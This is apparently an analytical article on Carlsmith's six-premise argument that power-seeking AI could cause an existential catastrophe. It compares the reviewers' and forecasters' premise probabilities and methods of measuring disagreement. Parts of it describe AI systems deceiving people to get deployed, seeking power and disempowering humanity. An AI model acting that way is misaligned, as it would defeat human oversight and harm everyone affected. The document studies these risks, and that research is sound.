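# Which premise of the AI catastrophe argument do people disagree about most? A comparison of structured elicitations

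## What are the premises, and which exercises asked about them?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through permanent loss of control over its future. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one. In a common version of the argument, people build AI systems that can plan and act on their own, some of those systems have goals their makers did not intend, and those systems take power from humans and keep it.

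Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ a great deal. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) gives the example of one expert who answers 15% and another who answers 80% to the same question, and adds that two meteorologists would rarely differ so much about rain. Overall estimates reveal little about why people disagree. One person may think that the relevant systems are a century away, while another may expect them soon but trust engineers to make them safe. Both could report 2%, and a third person who reports 30% would disagree with each of them about a different premise.

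The premises of the argument are the separate steps that together imply a catastrophe. The main reason for splitting the argument this way is that if people put a probability on each premise, a reader can see where they disagree.

### Conditional probability and the six premises

Much of the later work uses a set of premises from Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six steps and judges each on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold. A probability of this kind is a conditional probability. The probability of B given A, or P(B | A), equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to rain tomorrow, and 20% to rain together with a cancelled football match. Her probability of a cancelled match given rain is then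 20/50, or 40%. The same rule in reverse gives the probability of a whole chain:

P(all six premises) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

We can therefore infer little about how worried a person is overall from their answer to a late premise. Someone who thinks it almost impossible to build such systems in the next few decades has to assume that it is possible when judging how hard it would be to make them safe. She could give 5% to the first premise and 90% to the third without contradicting herself.

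The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives) and strategic awareness (their models of the world represent fairly accurately what they would gain from holding power over humans). In plain words, with his original figures, the six premises are:

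1. Timelines, 65%: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives, 80%: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty, 40%: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures, 65%: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do very large damage, on the order of a trillion dollars in total.
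5. Disempowerment, 40%: this power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe, 95%: that loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The product 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is 0.051, or about 5%. The running product is 52% after the second premise, 21% after the third, 13.5% after the fourth and 5.4% after the fifth, so the last premise lowers it very little.

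In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in forecasts of AI catastrophe, could find no published account of which premises' probabilities Carlsmith had changed. The six figures above therefore record Carlsmith's view in 2021, and he was unsure of them even then. When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

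### What the figures rest on

Carlsmith argues for some of these numbers at length and for others hardly at all. The 65% for timelines comes from his forecast of AI progress and from investigations at Open Philanthropy that his report does not go into. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. The 80% for incentives reflects his view that planning and strategic awareness will help with many tasks that people want AI to do. But he thinks collections of specialised systems, none of them an agent in the relevant sense, might do those tasks just as well.

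Premise 3, the misalignment step, gets the longest explanation, and Carlsmith is openly unsure about it, partly because he is unsure how hard alignment is in absolute terms. He expects trouble in controlling what a system trained by current methods will aim at, but he also thinks that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. He is also unsure how much harder it is to build an aligned system than a misaligned one that somebody would still want to deploy. A misaligned system could get deployed by deceiving people, behaving well until they release it, which Carlsmith regards as possible but fairly specific behaviour. He thinks ordinary testing would reveal many of the remaining problems. But developers may overrate their ability to control a very profitable system, or competition may push them to release one they know to be doubtful.

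For premise 4 he weighs the warning from smaller accidents against the number of actors involved and their differing levels of caution. For premise 5 he points out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than the end of human control everywhere. He admits he has thought little about premise 6.

Rohin Shah estimated probabilities for the same premises in the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got a total of 3%, then revised it to about 4% because he thought he had set premise 4 too low. He wrote that the main difference between them was that he was more optimistic about possible remedies. Readers could not have learned this from the totals of 4% and 5% alone, though Shah also called the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty in both.

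### Doubts about the split

Carlsmith lists several ways a chain of conditional probabilities can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the product. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, which makes the product a lower bound. He replies that a shorter chain, or a single direct forecast, can hide that many things must go wrong together. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland says he thinks that asking what must happen for catastrophe to occur, rather than what must happen for humanity to reach safety, may lower everyone's estimates.

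These worries mostly affect the total. A more serious problem for comparing premises is that two people may read the same premise differently. Premise 3 seems especially prone to this. At a workshop on the model from *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, several participants wanted to split the premise into one question about the chance that somebody builds misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. Respondents to Bates's own survey clearly had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. Some of the spread between people's probabilities for this premise may therefore come from how they define its terms.

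The argument can also be divided into premises in different ways. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) groups it into four claims (preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences), and Carlsmith's appendix has a version with three. A single doubt can affect several premises. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that premises 3 and 4 both depend on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal and that intelligent agents will therefore pursue it. A reader who rejects that idea has reason to assign both premises lower probabilities, and how much she lowers each one may be somewhat arbitrary.

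### The exercises

Expert elicitation means using formal methods to get probabilities from people and combine them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that it is often slow and expensive, which may help explain why few exercises have covered the whole chain of premises. Bates searched two online forums where people discuss AI risk and found that only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it put a probability on every step.

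Open Philanthropy had commissioned those reviews, asking philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to read the report and give their own figures. Twelve reviewers eventually let Carlsmith publish their comments. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put almost the same survey to 21 superforecasters, people who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments. Bates's survey had 42 respondents, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to distinguish a system that escapes control from one that somebody deliberately uses to do harm.

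The 2023 model, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, uses Carlsmith's six premises and the reviewers' estimates, and represents the variation among experts as a probability distribution.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters spent four months of 2022 making predictions about existential and catastrophic risks and trying to persuade one another, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The institute then ran a smaller follow-up with people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger, to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question. Surveys of AI researchers, mainly those led by Katja Grace, are a separate source of evidence.

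| Exercise | Year | Who answered | How many | Each premise asked separately? | Target date | Independent of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's own estimate | 2021 | The report's author | 1 | Yes, all six | 2070 | Source of the premises in the next four rows |
| Reviews of the report | 2021–23 | Philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters | 12 public reviews | Yes, all six | 2070 | Own judgements, but on the report's text |
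| Superforecaster study | 2023 | Good Judgment superforecasters | 21 | Yes, all six | 2070 | New respondents, same report |
| Bates's survey | 2022 | Volunteers interested in AI risk | 42 | Premises 2 to 6 and one extra step; a year in place of premise 1 | None | New answers, adapted premises |
| MTAIR quantitative model | 2023 | No new panel | None | Takes over all six | As in the report | No: reuses the reviewers' numbers |
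| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | 169 (80 and 89) | No: neighbouring questions on catastrophe, extinction and AI progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Yes, though some superforecasters may also have joined the 2023 study |
| Tournament follow-up | 2023 | People worried about AI and sceptics | 22 | No: overall risk and possible cruxes | Mainly 2100 | Partly: grew out of the tournament |
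| AI researcher surveys | 2016, 2022, 2023 | Authors of machine-learning papers | Hundreds to thousands per round | No: neighbouring questions on timing, outcomes and safety | Varies; often none | Yes |

Only the reviews, the superforecaster study and Bates's survey asked a group of people about the full chain of premises, or nearly all of it. All three took their premises from the same Carlsmith document, so any agreement among them about which premise divides people most could reflect its wording. Agreement between the reviews and the MTAIR model would be even weaker evidence, since both use the same numbers.

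The tournament and the researcher surveys don't have that problem, but they never asked for a probability of premise 3 given premises 1 and 2. They can show, for instance, whether people who expect a catastrophe also expect powerful AI sooner, and readers can try to infer from this where the disagreement lies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 214 of 272 experts completed three rounds of questions, has the same gap because it compares many kinds of AI risk rather than following one argument through its steps.

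### The claim under test

A common claim is that the misalignment step divides people most. Bates comes close to it when he calls the chance that alignment turns out to be easy the "best early differentiator" between low-risk and high-risk worlds. In its strict form, the claim is that premise 3 shows the widest spread in every group and on every reasonable measure.

There is some reason to expect the most disagreement about premise 3. It concerns a technical problem that nobody had solved when the exercises began, its wording can be read in different ways, and an answer near 40% leaves room for others to answer much higher or lower. But Carlsmith also gave 40% to the disempowerment premise, which depends on how governments, companies and armies would respond to an unprecedented emergency. The largest disagreement could also be about timelines, where estimates can differ by decades, or about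 developers' willingness to deploy doubtful systems, which affects both premise 3 and premise 4.

A single exercise would refute the claim that misalignment is the most disputed premise everywhere if it asked about every premise and found a clearly wider spread of answers on a different one. The weaker claim that misalignment is usually among the most disputed premises could still be true.

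## How can disagreement over a premise be measured?

To decide which premise people disagree about most, we need a measure of spread, meaning how far apart their probabilities for the same premise are. Different measures can rank premises differently. Suppose one person gives 90% to the first premise and 10% to the second, while another person gives 30% and 2%. They disagree more about the first premise if we measure the difference between their answers (60 percentage points, compared with 8), but more about the second if we measure the ratio (five times, compared with three).

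### Four measures

Let p be the higher of two people's probabilities for a premise, and q the lower.

- Difference in percentage points: 100 × (p − q)
- Ratio of probabilities: p / q
- Difference in log-odds: log(p/(1−p)) − log(q/(1−q))
- Share of the spread in the final answer: Cov(log pᵢ, log P) / Var(log P)

The odds of a premise are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. All the figures below use natural logarithms, so 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39.

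In the formula for the share, pᵢ is a person's probability for premise i, and P is her final answer, the product of all her probabilities. Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people who are above average on one quantity tend to be above average on the other. The share uses every respondent's answers. The other formulas compare only two answers, so an analyst with a larger panel has to choose a pair, either the highest and lowest or a less extreme one.

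Medical researchers face the same choice of scale when they compare the risk of illness with and without a treatment. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give the example of a blood pressure treatment that multiplies the risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients at mild risk and patients at moderate risk. The two groups benefit equally when measured by the ratio, but the risk falls by 0.6 percentage points for mild-risk patients (from 1.5% to 0.9%) and by 8 points for moderate-risk patients (from 20% to 12%).

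### An invented example

Two people judge a chain of three premises, A, B and C. Their final answers are 8.9% and 0.48%.

| Premise | First person | Second person | Points | Ratio | Log-odds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60 | 3.0 | 3.04 | 38% |
| B | 10% | 2% | 8 | 5.0 | 1.69 | 55% |
| C | 99% | 80% | 19 | 1.24 | 3.21 | 7% |

They disagree most about A in percentage points, about B by the ratio, and narrowly about C in log-odds. With just two people, a premise's share is the logarithm of the ratio between their answers on that premise, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their final answers. For B this is log 5 / log 18.6, or 55%, so B also ranks first by share.

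None of these rankings is wrong. Percentage points matter most to someone whose decision depends on a single premise. A $100 payment that depended on A would be worth $90 to the first person and $30 to the second, whereas the same payment depending on B would be worth $10 to one and $2 to the other. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using plain probabilities in a related dispute over how to combine two experts' views. In its example, one expert gives 1% and the other gives 10%. Averaging their probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging their log odds gives about 3.2%.

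The ratio shows how much a disagreement over one premise changes the final answer when the answers are multiplied together. If the second person adopted the first person's answer to B, her final answer would rise fivefold, from 0.48% to 2.4%. Adopting his answer to A would raise it to 1.4%, and adopting his answer to C would raise it only to about 0.6%. The ratio is therefore the natural measure to use when asking why people's overall estimates differ. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) takes a similar approach to the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The paper measures the uncertainty in each factor by how many orders of magnitude (powers of ten) it spans. The rate of star formation spans about 0.9 and the lifetime of a civilisation 8.3, so the lifetime can change the total far more.

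Log-odds track strength of opinion. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds on a premise by how many times more likely the evidence is if the premise is true than if it is false. The second person would need evidence with a ratio of about 25 to move from 80% to 99% on C. She would need a ratio of 21 to move from 30% to 90% on A, and only about 5 to move from 2% to 10% on B. By this measure, the two people disagree most about C, even though that disagreement hardly affects the total.

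Log-odds work poorly near 0% and 100%. Answers of 99% and 99.9% differ by 2.3 in log-odds, more than the answers to B do, but few people can tell such probabilities apart when judging an unprecedented event. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. If an analyst replaces 0% with 1%, the gap from an answer of 50% is 4.6, but if the analyst uses 0.1% instead, the gap is 6.9.

### Stating a premise as its negation

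Someone who gives 99% to C also gives 1% to its negation, so it arguably shouldn't matter which of the two the questionnaire asks about, but the choice changes the ratio a lot. The answers to the negation of A are 10% and 70%, a ratio of 7. The answers to the negation of B are 90% and 98%, a ratio of 1.09, and those to the negation of C are 1% and 20%, a ratio of 20. This reverses the ranking by ratio from B, A, C to C, A, B. Differences in percentage points and in log-odds keep the same size, because negation only reverses their sign.

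This problem has been known in medicine since at least 1958, when the Canadian biostatistician Mindel C. Sheps asked in the title of an article whether researchers should count the living or the dead (Huitfeldt, 2022, *Mindel C. Sheps*). The log-odds difference avoids the choice because it combines both ratios. The ratio for a premise times the ratio for its negation equals the ratio of the odds. For A, the ratio of the odds is 3 × 7 = 21, so the log-odds difference is ln 21 = 3.04.

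Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, prove that if the ratios for two premises and the ratios for their negations give the same ranking, percentage points and log-odds give that ranking too. They also calculate that the two ratios conflict one time in six when all four probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. Their calculation takes into account which probability in each pair is higher. The two pairs run in opposite directions half the time, and no conflict can arise in those cases. The ratio used here always divides the higher answer by the lower, ignoring direction, so the figure becomes one in three. In the invented example, the two ratios conflict for every pair of premises, which is why the measures disagree so much.

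The direction in which a premise is stated sometimes matters, however. The probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises multiply to the probability of catastrophe only if the premises are stated as he states them, not negated. That is a good reason to use the ratios for the premises as stated when explaining why people's estimates of catastrophe differ, but a weaker one when asking which question divides people most, regardless of what follows from it.

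### Shares of the total and correlated answers

The shares sum to 1 because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

The variance of log P is its covariance with itself, which splits in the same way:

Var(log P) = Cov(log p₁, log P) + Cov(log p₂, log P) + … + Cov(log pₙ, log P)

Dividing both sides by Var(log P) leaves 1 on the left and the shares on the right.

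Economists use this formula to explain why some countries are richer than others. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare (1997), in *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics*, used it to split differences in output per worker across 98 countries into a share for productivity and a share for capital. They note that each share is also the slope of a regression line. Here, a share of 55% for B means that a person whose final answer is 1% higher than average (1% of its value, not one percentage point) gives B a probability about 0.55% higher than average. *Risk Sharing and the Adoption of the Euro* (2022) applies the same identity to growth rates and shows that the shares still sum to 1 within each subgroup of a sample. An analyst could therefore calculate them separately for people worried about AI and for sceptics.

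Correlations between answers strongly affect the shares. Suppose the two people swap their answers to C, so that the first gives 80% and the second 99%. The spread on C stays the same in points, ratio and log-odds. But the person with the higher final answer now gives the lower answer to C, so the disagreement on C partly cancels the disagreements on A and B. The shares become 44% for A, 65% for B and −9% for C. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, describe the same effect in finance, where an asset that offsets the risk of the others contributes negatively to the portfolio's variance.

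Cancellation can also make the shares useless. If two people differ by a factor of 3 on one premise and by a factor of 2.5 in the opposite direction on another, their totals differ by a factor of only 1.2, and the shares are 603% and −503%. If their totals are equal, there is no difference to divide up, so the shares are undefined even if the two people disagree strongly about the premises.

Positive correlation between answers to two premises can increase both premises' shares of the variance. Suppose the log probabilities people give for three premises each have a variance of 1 across a large panel. Answers to the first two have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both depend on how optimistic people are about engineers, and answers to the third are uncorrelated with either. The variance of the total is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. The two correlated premises each receive a share of 1.8/4.6, or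 39%, and the third receives 22%, although people disagree about all three equally.

The formula splits the overlap between two correlated premises equally, but other rules are possible. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) warns that there is no unique way to divide the variance when inputs depend on one another. Some methods remove the overlap from one input at a time, so their results can depend on the order, and six premises can be ordered in 720 ways. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues defend the equal split. They add the parts of a sum one at a time, record how much each addition changes the variance, and average over every order. The average for each part always equals its covariance with the total. It follows that the share of two merged premises is the sum of their separate shares, which is convenient when somebody regroups the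 argument.

Another option is to report the overlap separately. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) attributes 71% of the growth in the variance of income per worker since 1980 to productivity, −59% to capital and 88% to the covariance between them, which is the overlap. When the overlap is the largest item, it is hard to say which cause matters most, and this is one reason the paper gives for preferring a method based on percentiles.

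A premise's share also does not measure how much disagreement would disappear if everyone agreed on that premise. In the example with three equally disputed premises, if everyone came to agree on one of the correlated pair and kept their other answers, the variance would fall from 4.6 to 2. That is a drop of 57%, even though the premise's share was 39%. In practice, people might also change their answers on the other premise in the pair, if what persuaded them bears on both.

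### Extreme respondents

The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest depends on two people, however large the panel. Suppose nine people answer two further premises, D and E, as follows:

- D: 1%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 50%, 55%, 60%, 60%, 70%
- E: 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%

The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest is 70 for D and 8 for E. But eight of the nine people largely agree about D, and the ratio of 70 comes from the one person who answered 1%.

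Quartiles reduce the influence of such a person. The lower quartile is the value a quarter of the way up the sorted list, and the upper quartile is three quarters of the way up. In a list of nine, these are the third and seventh answers. The ratio of the upper quartile to the lower is 1.3 for D (60% to 45%) and 3 for E (60% to 20%). The median, or middle answer, is similarly stable and is useful for comparing groups. Removing the 1% answer moves the median for D only from 50% to 52.5%.

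A leave-one-out check repeats the calculation with each respondent removed in turn. For E, the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest stays between 5.3 and 8. For D, it falls from 70 to 1.75 when the person who answered 1% is removed, so any claim that D is the more disputed premise depends entirely on that person's answer. The check is just as important for shares, because variance depends on squared distances. Removing the same person reduces the variance of the logarithms for D from 1.78 to 0.03.

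Sandberg and colleagues used a related check, the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the original estimates, with repetition, and recalculates the result each time. They had combined published estimates of the Drake factors and found a 30% chance that the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is below one. The bootstrap interval for that chance ran from 27% to 52%, which they took as evidence that the result was not due solely to a few outlying estimates.

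Someone who gives an extreme answer, such as 1% for D, may have misread the question or may have an argument that the others have not considered. Quartiles don't show that answer in either case. They can also hide a real minority view, since up to a quarter of a panel can hold it without moving the quartile much. Among the twelve public reviewers of Carlsmith's report, that would be two or three people. It is therefore better to report the full range with the quartiles, and to read the comments of whoever gave the extreme answers.

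### Disagreement and uncertainty

The premise people are most unsure about may not be the one they disagree about most. If everyone gives a premise 50%, nobody knows whether it is true, but the spread is zero on every measure that compares two answers. The spread is large if half the panel gives 1% and the other half 99%, even though each person is nearly certain.

People can also be unsure which probability to give. Carlsmith, for example, gave a range of 1% to 40%, and its two ends shouldn't be counted as a disagreement. Conversely, some later models use a distribution fitted to several experts' answers as a measure of uncertainty. This can understate uncertainty, because experts who share a source or an assumption may agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Published estimates for the Drake equation differ by many orders of magnitude, but Sandberg and colleagues still thought the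 range was too narrow, which they attributed to overconfidence.

A person's own uncertainty can still inflate the measured disagreement. Two people with identical views could give estimates that differ tenfold if they were asked on different days and their estimates varied with mood as much as Carlsmith's did. An exercise would have to ask the same people the same questions more than once to separate this variation from lasting differences of opinion.

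## Where did the reviewers of the power-seeking report disagree most?

The twelve public reviewers of Carlsmith's report put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%. They read the same text and almost all answered the same questions, so their figures should show fairly directly which premises they disagree about. But with only twelve reviewers, a few unusual answers change the ranking of the premises.

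### How Open Philanthropy collected the reviews

Carlsmith published most of the reviews together in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in December 2021. He added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith explained how Open Philanthropy found the reviewers. It approached a few because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted to hear their best objections. It approached others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, and some volunteered after it wrote to the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford University. One reader was surprised to see so few mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith replied that he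 would like more reviews from them, but that their reactions had not been the priority.

We therefore can't infer much about experts in general from the width of the spread, since Open Philanthropy chose reviewers partly to get disagreement. This selection could also have increased disagreement on one premise more than on the others. If the known optimists and pessimists had already argued in public about alignment, their answers would probably differ most on premise 3.

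Ben Garfinkel's completed copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* shows the full questionnaire. It followed the order of the report, with a question about whether each part was persuasive and then one about the rough probability of the premise by 2070, given the earlier premises. A footnote explained these probabilities through bets. Someone gives a claim less than 10% if she would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on 1 than when the claim comes true. The questionnaire ended with Carlsmith's own six probabilities, a request for comments on them and a question about the overall probability.

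Reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's figures in the report, which probably pulled some of their answers towards his. Leopold Aschenbrenner simply accepts three of the six figures in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021).

### The answers

All figures are percentages. Carlsmith's own are in the last row.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
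|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares, three premises | 85 | blank | 95 (given timelines only) | 95 for premises 4 to 6 together | – | – | over 77 |
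| Soares, six premises | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | blank | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 (unclear) | 50 | blank | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |

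Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, did not fill in the form. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he answers the shorter version of the argument from the report's appendix, then adds six off-the-cuff figures for the full version. Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave mostly limits instead of exact figures and may have misread the catastrophe premise. Anonymous 2's timelines answer could mean either more than 99% or more than 0.99%.

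Reviewers can reach similar overall estimates while disagreeing widely about individual premises. David Wallace and Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, both arrived at about 2%. Wallace gave 10% to the timelines premise and 95% to the high-impact failures premise, while Anonymous 1 gave them 90% and 10%, respectively.

### The spread of each premise

The tables below use only the nine reviewers who gave a definite figure for all six premises, so that the same people judge every premise. In each cell, the first number covers all nine and the second leaves out David Thorstad, whose total is about 18,000 times lower than the next lowest. The first table compares the highest and lowest answers, and its last column gives each premise's share of the spread in the final answers.

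| Premise | Ratio | Points | Log-odds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 3.6 / 3.6 | 65 / 65 | 3.30 / 3.30 | 1% / 20% |
| Incentives | 4.5 / 1.8 | 70 / 40 | 3.58 / 2.20 | 9% / 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 800 / 5.3 | 79.9 / 65 | 8.29 / 3.12 | 48% / 25% |
| High-impact failures | 9.0 / 9.0 | 80 / 80 | 4.39 / 4.39 | 6% / 17% |
| Disempowerment | 190 / 4.8 | 94.5 / 75 | 8.24 / 4.33 | 36% / 25% |
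| Catastrophe | 2.0 / 2.0 | 48 / 48 | 3.89 / 3.89 | 0% / 11% |

Across all nine reviewers, disagreement is greatest on alignment difficulty by ratio, by share and, very narrowly, by log-odds, but greatest on disempowerment in percentage points. Alignment's lead depends on Thorstad's answer of 0.1%. If he had answered 0.5%, as he did for disempowerment, the ratio for alignment would be 160 and disempowerment would lead on both ratio and log-odds.

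Without Thorstad, the reviewers disagree most about high-impact failures, whether we measure by ratio, points or log-odds. That result also depends on one reviewer, Anonymous 1, who answered 10%. If we remove that reviewer too, the ratio for high-impact failures falls from 9 to 2.25. The shares for alignment and disempowerment are nearly equal without Thorstad, and the share for timelines is only a little lower.

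The next table compares the upper and lower quartiles.

| Premise | Ratio | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1.4 / 1.5 | 20 / 27 | 0.90 / 1.18 |
| Incentives | 1.6 / 1.3 | 30 / 21 | 1.39 / 1.09 |
| Alignment difficulty | 1.9 / 1.6 | 35 / 28 | 1.50 / 1.20 |
| High-impact failures | 2.0 / 1.7 | 40 / 35 | 1.79 / 1.65 |
| Disempowerment | 2.7 / 1.8 | 50 / 38 | 2.23 / 1.75 |
| Catastrophe | 1.3 / 1.3 | 23 / 22 | 2.79 / 2.08 |

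The reviewers disagreed most about the disempowerment premise when disagreement is measured by ratio or in percentage points, with or without Thorstad. Measured by log-odds, they disagreed most about the catastrophe premise, because its quartiles of 75% and 98% correspond to odds of 3 to 1 and 49 to 1. That disagreement hardly affects anyone's overall estimate, since moving from 75% to 98% multiplies the estimate by only 1.3.

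Disempowerment's lead is not secure either. If we add Wallace's answers and Soares's six quick figures, the quartile ratio is 2.1 for both alignment and disempowerment, and 2.0 for high-impact failures. Anonymous 2's answer on the catastrophe premise, "far below 0.1%", has a bigger effect on the full range. Even if we read it as exactly 0.1%, that premise has a ratio of 980 and comes first on all three measures that compare the highest and lowest answers, though this result is meaningless if the reviewer misread the premise.

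With all nine reviewers included, disempowerment ranks first or second for disagreement in every column, while alignment ranges from first to fourth. This panel's results therefore don't support the strict claim that misalignment is the most disputed premise on every reasonable measure.

Alignment difficulty's high rankings come from two of the nine reviewers, Garfinkel and Thorstad, the only ones who put it below 20%. Across the 36 possible pairs of reviewers, the premise with the largest ratio between the two answers is alignment difficulty in 15 pairs, high-impact failures in 9, disempowerment in 7, incentives in 4 and timelines in 1. All 15 of the alignment pairs include Garfinkel or Thorstad. The other seven reviewers put alignment difficulty between 40% and 80%, and it never has the largest ratio in the 21 pairs among them.

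The reviewers seem to agree most about the incentives premise. Four of the twelve repeated Carlsmith's 80%, and only Thorstad went below 50%. Without him, the highest and lowest answers are closer together than on any other premise. But three reviewers answered exactly 50%, so with all nine included the quartile ratio is slightly higher than for timelines. Some reviewers may also have answered 80% because they read Carlsmith's figure first.

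### Two reviewers compared with Carlsmith

Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner reached almost the same total, roughly a tenth of Carlsmith's, by disagreeing with him about different premises.

| Premise | Garfinkel: ratio | Points | Log-odds | Aschenbrenner: ratio | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2.2 | 35 | 1.47 | 2.6 | 40 | 1.72 |
| Incentives | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
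| Alignment difficulty | 2.7 | 25 | 1.33 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-impact failures | 1.3 | 15 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disempowerment | 1.3 | 10 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Catastrophe | 1.3 | 20 | 1.85 | 1.9 | 45 | 2.94 |

Garfinkel differs from Carlsmith most on alignment difficulty (premise 3) when their probabilities are compared by ratio, with timelines a close second. The largest gap is on timelines when measured in percentage points, and on the catastrophe premise when measured in log-odds. Garfinkel himself names alignment difficulty as the most important point of disagreement, which matches the ratio comparison.

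Measured by ratio, Aschenbrenner differs from Carlsmith most on timelines and not at all on alignment difficulty. But he describes his two main disagreements as "correction" (whether people could stop misaligned systems that had begun to do damage) and catastrophe. His answers on these last two premises multiply to 10%, against 38% for Carlsmith. That ratio, 3.8, is larger than the ratio for timelines, so his description fits the numbers if we treat the two premises as one.

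His 40% for alignment difficulty (premise 3) is the same as the other man's, but they disagree here too, because they pictured different systems. He thinks most of that probability belongs to systems that are only subtly misaligned, not to systems that deceive people for decades while planning to take over. He says he found the separate probabilities less useful from this point on. For disempowerment, he mostly counted only the catastrophic kind, and he notes that he would have given the catastrophe premise less than 50% if he had also counted milder kinds.

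The other reviewers' largest disagreements with Carlsmith are also spread across several premises. By ratio, and with Soares's six quick figures, the largest disagreement is over alignment difficulty for Garfinkel, Levinstein, Neel Nanda and Thorstad, timelines for Aschenbrenner and Wallace, and high-impact failures for Christian Tarsney and Anonymous 1. It is over disempowerment for Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Soares, who have the three highest totals.

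### Reasons for the alignment figures

Garfinkel accepts that most possible objectives would give a capable planner some reason to gain power, but he doubts that this tells us much about the systems people will train. In one of his examples, a robot is misaligned in one respect without seeking power. Its trainers penalise it for anything close to violence and for using the only fire exit in its training building. In a new building, it uses the fire exits there but still never hurts anyone.

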